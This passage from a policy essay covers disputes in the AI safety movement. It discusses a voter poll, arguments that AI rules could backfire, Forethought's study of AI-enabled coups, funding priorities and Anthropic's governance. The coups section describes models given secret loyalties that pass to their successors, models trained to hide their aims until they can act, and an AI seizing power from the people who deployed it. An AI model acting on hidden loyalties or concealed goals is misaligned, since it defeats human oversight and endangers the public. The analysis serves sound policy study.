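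Either choice harms the techno-optimist position in some way. An advocate who keeps quiet about a bad argument over water may help to block a data centre, but also strengthens the kind of opposition that stops reactors. Mowshowitz's opponents feared this when they spoke as if progress in every field rose or fell together.

Others in the movement think it can't be choosy about its allies. Transformer describes a San Francisco protest in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, many with signs that only insiders would understand. Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with groups that have power of their own, and that people will turn out in large numbers over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about preventing extinction but thinks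 advocates need to take "side roads" to reach that goal. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, once firmly committed to technical work, met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement that takes up every concern about AI will drop extinction first, because the fewest people share that concern. He also thinks that popular causes, such as a halt to data centres, often make poor policy. In his view, the safety community's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run popular movement could lose both.

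Sherman's career gives Leicht some support. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the wording. McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whichever groups show up. Both could be right, since a coalition might get a law passed that covers data centres in detail without addressing superintelligence.

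### What voters want

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, suggests that the public is more moderate than either the protesters or Andreessen. The poll asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The institute isn't neutral. It has pressed for stronger regulation of AI since its founding in 2023, although its report presents it as a source of independent research.

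| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |
| A local data centre with AI rules or no data centre | 47% | 38% |
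| No data centre or one without AI rules | 57% | 21% |

The wording probably helped the institute's side. One option was mandatory standards that would stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, and the other was no regulation, with all responsibility for crimes left to users. Hardly anyone in Washington proposes the second. Leading the Future says it wants light national rules, so the question about required and voluntary review is closer to the actual dispute, and respondents still preferred required review by almost three to one.

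The respondents came from online panels of volunteers, and the margin of error was 4.2 points. In 2023 the institute paid YouGov, an established pollster, to repeat some of its questions and reported similar answers, which suggests the panels may be sound. But YouGov used the same wording, so the comparison can't show whether the questions were slanted.

Voters seem closer to Public First than to MIRI. The ban in the poll, which resembles MIRI's demand, would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe, and only 21% preferred it to standards. Yet 82% also agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. At least 48% of the sample must have both preferred standards and agreed with that statement. They may have thought that AI could become much more powerful without becoming smarter than people, or they may have agreed because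 the statement sounded reasonable, as people in surveys often do.

Safety researchers may support stopping AI development more than the public does, but the two surveys aren't really comparable because AE Studio's question about a pause didn't offer mandatory standards as an alternative.

The public doesn't share the movement's enthusiasm for the technology. In the institute's poll, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI's growth and 18% were more excited. Voters' reasons for concern also differ from the movement's. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

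Only 16% of voters want federal law to bar states from regulating AI, while 20% would let states make their own rules indefinitely. Half would let states do so until Congress acts, which is close to the deal that many safety advocates were willing to consider over the FRONTIER Act.

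## Fear of concentrated power and fear of bad policy

Voters who want mandatory safety standards for AI trust governments to write good ones and not to misuse the power to enforce them. Some people who worry about extinction don't trust governments to do either. They fear that AI rules will backfire, or that a few people will use AI to take over a country and keep it. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Bad policy is an existential risk only indirectly, when it makes extinction or permanent dictatorship more likely.

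### How AI rules could backfire

Tabarrok's case against AI regulation starts with politicians' incentives. He argues that they have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside their own country and after they had left office. He sees the same neglect in how they handle public debt and climate change. But they have strong reasons to want better weapons than rival countries. He therefore expects them to restrict private companies while continuing to use AI for drones, policing and propaganda.

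His precedent is nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly. They cracked down on civilian power while racing one another to build weapons that could destroy civilisation. If AI rules work the same way, they could slow AI overall and still leave more of it in the hands of armies and police forces. Even people who want AI to arrive later therefore have reason to doubt that every rule that delays it makes people safer.

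Tabarrok also expects other groups to take over the safety campaign. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatens humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for musicians and local newspapers. Tabarrok compares the safety campaign with the environmental movement of the 1970s, which won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed. He says those laws now hinder wind and solar farms while exempting oil and gas. He thinks AI campaigners could hardly hope to be more successful than that movement.

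The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because strict rules on reactors can't have caused the arms race. The United States built bombs before anyone had a nuclear power station, and its stockpile peaked in the late 1960s, several years before the law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The example does show that governments tend to exempt their own weapons from regulation. The European Union's AI Act likewise doesn't apply to systems that armies use only for military purposes.

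AI also differs from nuclear technology in that companies develop the most capable models, for commercial reasons. As one of Tabarrok's readers pointed out, rules that slow those companies will slow military AI too, whatever the government intends. That would stop being true if governments replaced the companies with their own laboratories. The same reader denied that the amount of government is a single quantity. A state could leave every AI company alone and still spend heavily on autonomous weapons.

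### Judging a rule by its own effects

Another reader objected that Tabarrok should judge particular proposals rather than whole fields of regulation. German energy policy may have been bad overall, the reader argued, but the people who pushed for solar research in the early 2000s did a lot of good without having to support restrictions on nuclear power. Politicians were going to make energy policy anyway, and they will do the same for AI. If safety advocates stay away, AI policy will include what copyright holders and unions ask for but not the measures that might prevent a catastrophe. Tabarrok agreed that this was fair but answered that even narrow campaigns rely on public fear of AI, which others can use to pass different laws.

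Someone else asked why anyone would trust companies instead, since they care about the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the future, because it affects the price they can sell at. A farmer who is about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would make the farm worth less. But the farmer owns the soil and so bears the loss from damaging it, whereas shareholders in an AI company can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does to everyone else. Its share price is therefore a poor guide to how much risk of catastrophe it should take.

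The most useful argument in the replies was between Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, who both feared AI. Kokotajlo objected that advocates such as Yudkowsky already know that regulation often misfires or ends up serving the companies it was meant to restrain, but want it anyway because they think "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, distrusted this reasoning. He quoted a maxim that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, because their best hope is that they are wrong, in which case drastic measures could do harm. He thought that rules strict enough to satisfy the most pessimistic advocates had a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies.

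Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would halve the risk from AI but create an 8% risk of permanent dictatorship. Someone who put the risk from AI at 80% would expect the law to cut the total risk to about 45%, while someone who put it at 10% would expect the total to rise to about 13%. This is why Ngo doubted that the two groups were still natural allies, even though both take extinction seriously and might agree about everything else.

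Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. He said he didn't want more AI regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project, and to publish their reasons for thinking those systems have the intended goals. He supports some rules partly because he thinks they would make totalitarianism less likely.

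Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor whose parents lived under a totalitarian government, supports a pause because he thinks AGI makes totalitarianism more likely and wants more time to work out how to prevent it. Another commenter preferred extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state, and expected any realistic pause to bind everyone except the most powerful. Kokotajlo, who shared some of this worry, said that campaigners want a pause that applies to the leading companies, but that the policies then under discussion might well exempt them. He said his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI.

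### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes in detail how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Two of the researchers behind it did most of their work on the subject while working at Open Philanthropy, and its reviewers included Toner, Karnofsky and Kokotajlo. So this fear of concentrated power comes from the centre of the safety community, which critics often accuse of wanting central control.

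The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak or delay, and workers can strike. A ruler with AI systems that could do all of their jobs would no longer need that cooperation.

An army might openly give its machines the wrong loyalties. Suppose it buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. In a crisis, the robots might follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Armies that fear a rival may deploy such robots in a hurry.

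Loyalties could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced most of the company's researchers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, including any that the army later bought. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them, although the deception is still crude.

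A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall as costs rise, and expects fewer people inside each project to have access once AI can do the research. Someone with sole use of a superhuman system could ask it to plan an election campaign, hack the army's drones or design new weapons in secret. They wouldn't have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out.

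These scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published them in April 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, but armies still consist mostly of people, and the most dramatic scenarios depend on that changing.

Solving alignment wouldn't prevent a coup and might make one easier because, as Nielsen warned, obedient AI can serve dangerous people. A coup could also lead to a takeover by AI. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it with weapons and can't easily have other people monitor it. If the AI has been hiding its own aims, it may soon take power from them.

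Forethought's researchers want AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or plant a secret loyalty in a model. Outside auditors would examine the models and the training data, and ideally the training code too. Companies would split the development of each model between separate teams and store digital fingerprints of finished models, so that nobody, including the chief executive, could tamper with them unnoticed. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person would command enough of it to stage a coup.

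They also want companies to share dangerous abilities with a limited group, including auditors and representatives of different branches of government. Giving everyone the ability to design weapons would help terrorists, but giving it to one person would make a coup much easier.

Most of these safeguards are forms of regulation, and several would restrict the government itself, but a head of state planning a coup could be among the people responsible for enforcing them. Forethought answers that nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to agree on protections now. It adds that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would not try if it looked difficult. The first argument should persuade rival parties or companies of similar strength, but it is less likely to persuade a president who already commands the army.

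### What safety leaders want to fund

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field, surveyed people who were going to attend. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 wanted the community to put more resources into addressing AI-enabled human takeover. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average answer was +0.78 for human takeover and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI.

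Respondents still feared misaligned AI. The median respondent saw a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control before 2100. But the question was about changing the current division of resources, and alignment already gets a lot of them. The preference for spending less on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who didn't expect AGI until after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more. At least one respondent favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

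The leaders also chose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed a large increase in resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. Many of the leaders fear what governments could do with AI but still think that persuading governments deserves more resources.

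One critic thought the result reflected the organisers' circle more than the field. The organisers had invited people who broadly shared their outlook and had recommended memos in which prominent members of that circle called for more work on human takeover. They then polled the guests and reported the answers as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Ngo named MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning among the schools of thought outside the circle, though an attendee said about half of the groups on his list were decently represented.

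An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent. This partly addresses the concern about the reading list, but not the one about who was invited. The survey is good evidence that an influential part of the community takes dictatorship seriously, but it doesn't reliably show what protesters or people who want a complete halt think.

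### One project or ten

Anyone who fears both AI and the people who control it has to decide how many organisations should build the most advanced systems. A single project wouldn't have to race, so it could spend more on safety, and it might protect its models better from theft. But no outsider would know enough to audit it, and nobody else would have AI strong enough to resist it. Forethought advises against centralising development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

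An invented example shows how much depends on numbers that nobody has. Call it an accident if AI escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe, and a seizure if people use AI to take power permanently. If the two are independent, with probabilities *a* and *s*, the chance of at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*).

| Arrangement | Accident | Seizure | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
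| One project | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Ten projects | 15% | 2% | 16.7% |
| Ten projects, fewer accidents | 8% | 2% | 9.8% |

One project is safer than ten if racing raises the accident risk to 15%, but ten are clearly safer if it raises the risk to only 8%. The ranking changes at about 12.8%. Two experts who disagree only about how much racing increases the risk could therefore recommend opposite policies.

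Even without a race, the accident risk from ten projects would depend heavily on how similar the companies' mistakes were. If each project had the same 5% risk as the single project and their accidents were independent, the chance of at least one accident would be about 40%. If they all used the same methods and would all fail for the same reason, it would still be 5%.

The totals also treat an accident and a seizure as equally bad. The commenter who would prefer extinction to totalitarianism wouldn't accept that. If a seizure is *w* times as bad as an accident, and an accident would leave no one able to seize anything, the expected harm is

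*a* + (1 − *a*)*sw*.

Moral views can change whether one project or ten is better, even when everybody agrees on the probabilities. With a 15% accident risk, ten projects become better once *w* is above about 1.3. With an 8% accident risk, one project becomes better again if *w* is below about 0.4, a value that might suit someone who thinks most dictatorships eventually fall.

Having ten companies also does little to stop a head of state who can give orders to all of them. The 2% figure assumes that courts, legislatures and armies keep working well enough to prevent that.

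### Rules that reduce both dangers

Policymakers don't always have to choose between the two dangers. Sorting some common proposals by their likely effects gives a fairly clear pattern.

| Policy | Risk from AI itself | Risk from people who control AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports on what companies' internal models can do | Lower | Lower |
| Audits that also look for secret loyalties | Lower | Lower |
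| Security measures that also restrict executives | Lower | Lower |
| A pause that binds companies and armies | Lower | Lower while it lasts |
| A pause that exempts armies | Perhaps lower | Higher |
| One national AI project | Perhaps lower | Higher |
| Free release of the most capable models | Higher | Mixed |

The last row is mixed because free release would stop a small group from keeping the best AI to itself, but would also spread hacking abilities that let a few people disrupt a state. The policies near the top mostly give outsiders more information or let more people say no. Toner favoured several of them because they leave room for a dynamic society. The secure software that d/acc promotes would help against both a rogue AI and a general plotting to seize power.

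Some proposals are hard to classify. Kokotajlo's most ambitious idea is a single AGI project under the United Nations, in which a diverse group of countries could see the work and vote on each major training run. The votes would spread power among governments, but everyone would still depend on one project. A government power to block dangerous models could prevent an accident, but officials could also use it to punish a company they disliked. Safety advocates disliked the court hearing in Anthropic's draft bill, but it would protect companies against a president who used safety as a pretext.

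In 2023, many safety advocates favoured licences and a small number of leading projects, both of which risk concentrating power. The state laws they have backed since then pose less of that risk. The advocates may have become more worried about dictatorship, as the 2026 survey suggests, or they may just have backed the bills that could pass.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI over safety, so how they have divided control of their own company is a good test of what such people do when they hold power. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg's October Fortune article, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), describes five classes of stock, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the employees' rights.

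| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% altogether |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
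| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders' special share pays them nothing, and the company can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away 98% without losing a say in how the special share is used. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

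Earlier in the year, critics worried more about investors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported a warning from Harvard Law. Anthropic's new structure largely removes the danger that public shareholders will force it to release something reckless, because they can't outvote the founders. But it does so by giving half the votes to seven people, including the siblings Dario Amodei, who is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board.

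The trust is the main check on the founders. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose four of the seven directors, while the founders control the vote for the other three. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders helped select the first trustees. It quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

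The trust's right to choose most of the board gives it a majority of votes only if it fills its seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of the trust's four seats was empty before the share sale. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties, so he would have had the deciding vote if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank. They are odd choices for judging whether a model might escape. They make more sense as a check on concentrated power, since Bernanke has led an institution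 whose independence from politicians matters a great deal.

OpenAI's rules are stronger in one respect. Its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Stokel-Walker found no equally clear statement of who at Anthropic has the final say over a release. But OpenAI's history shows that formal powers may have little effect. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure.

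By Forethought's standards, Anthropic has protected itself better against its investors than against its founders. An executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would need access to the training process, and voting rules don't prevent that. At present, employees might notice and object, but far fewer people will be in a position to notice if Anthropic succeeds in having AI improve AI. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that this is the company's core plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.
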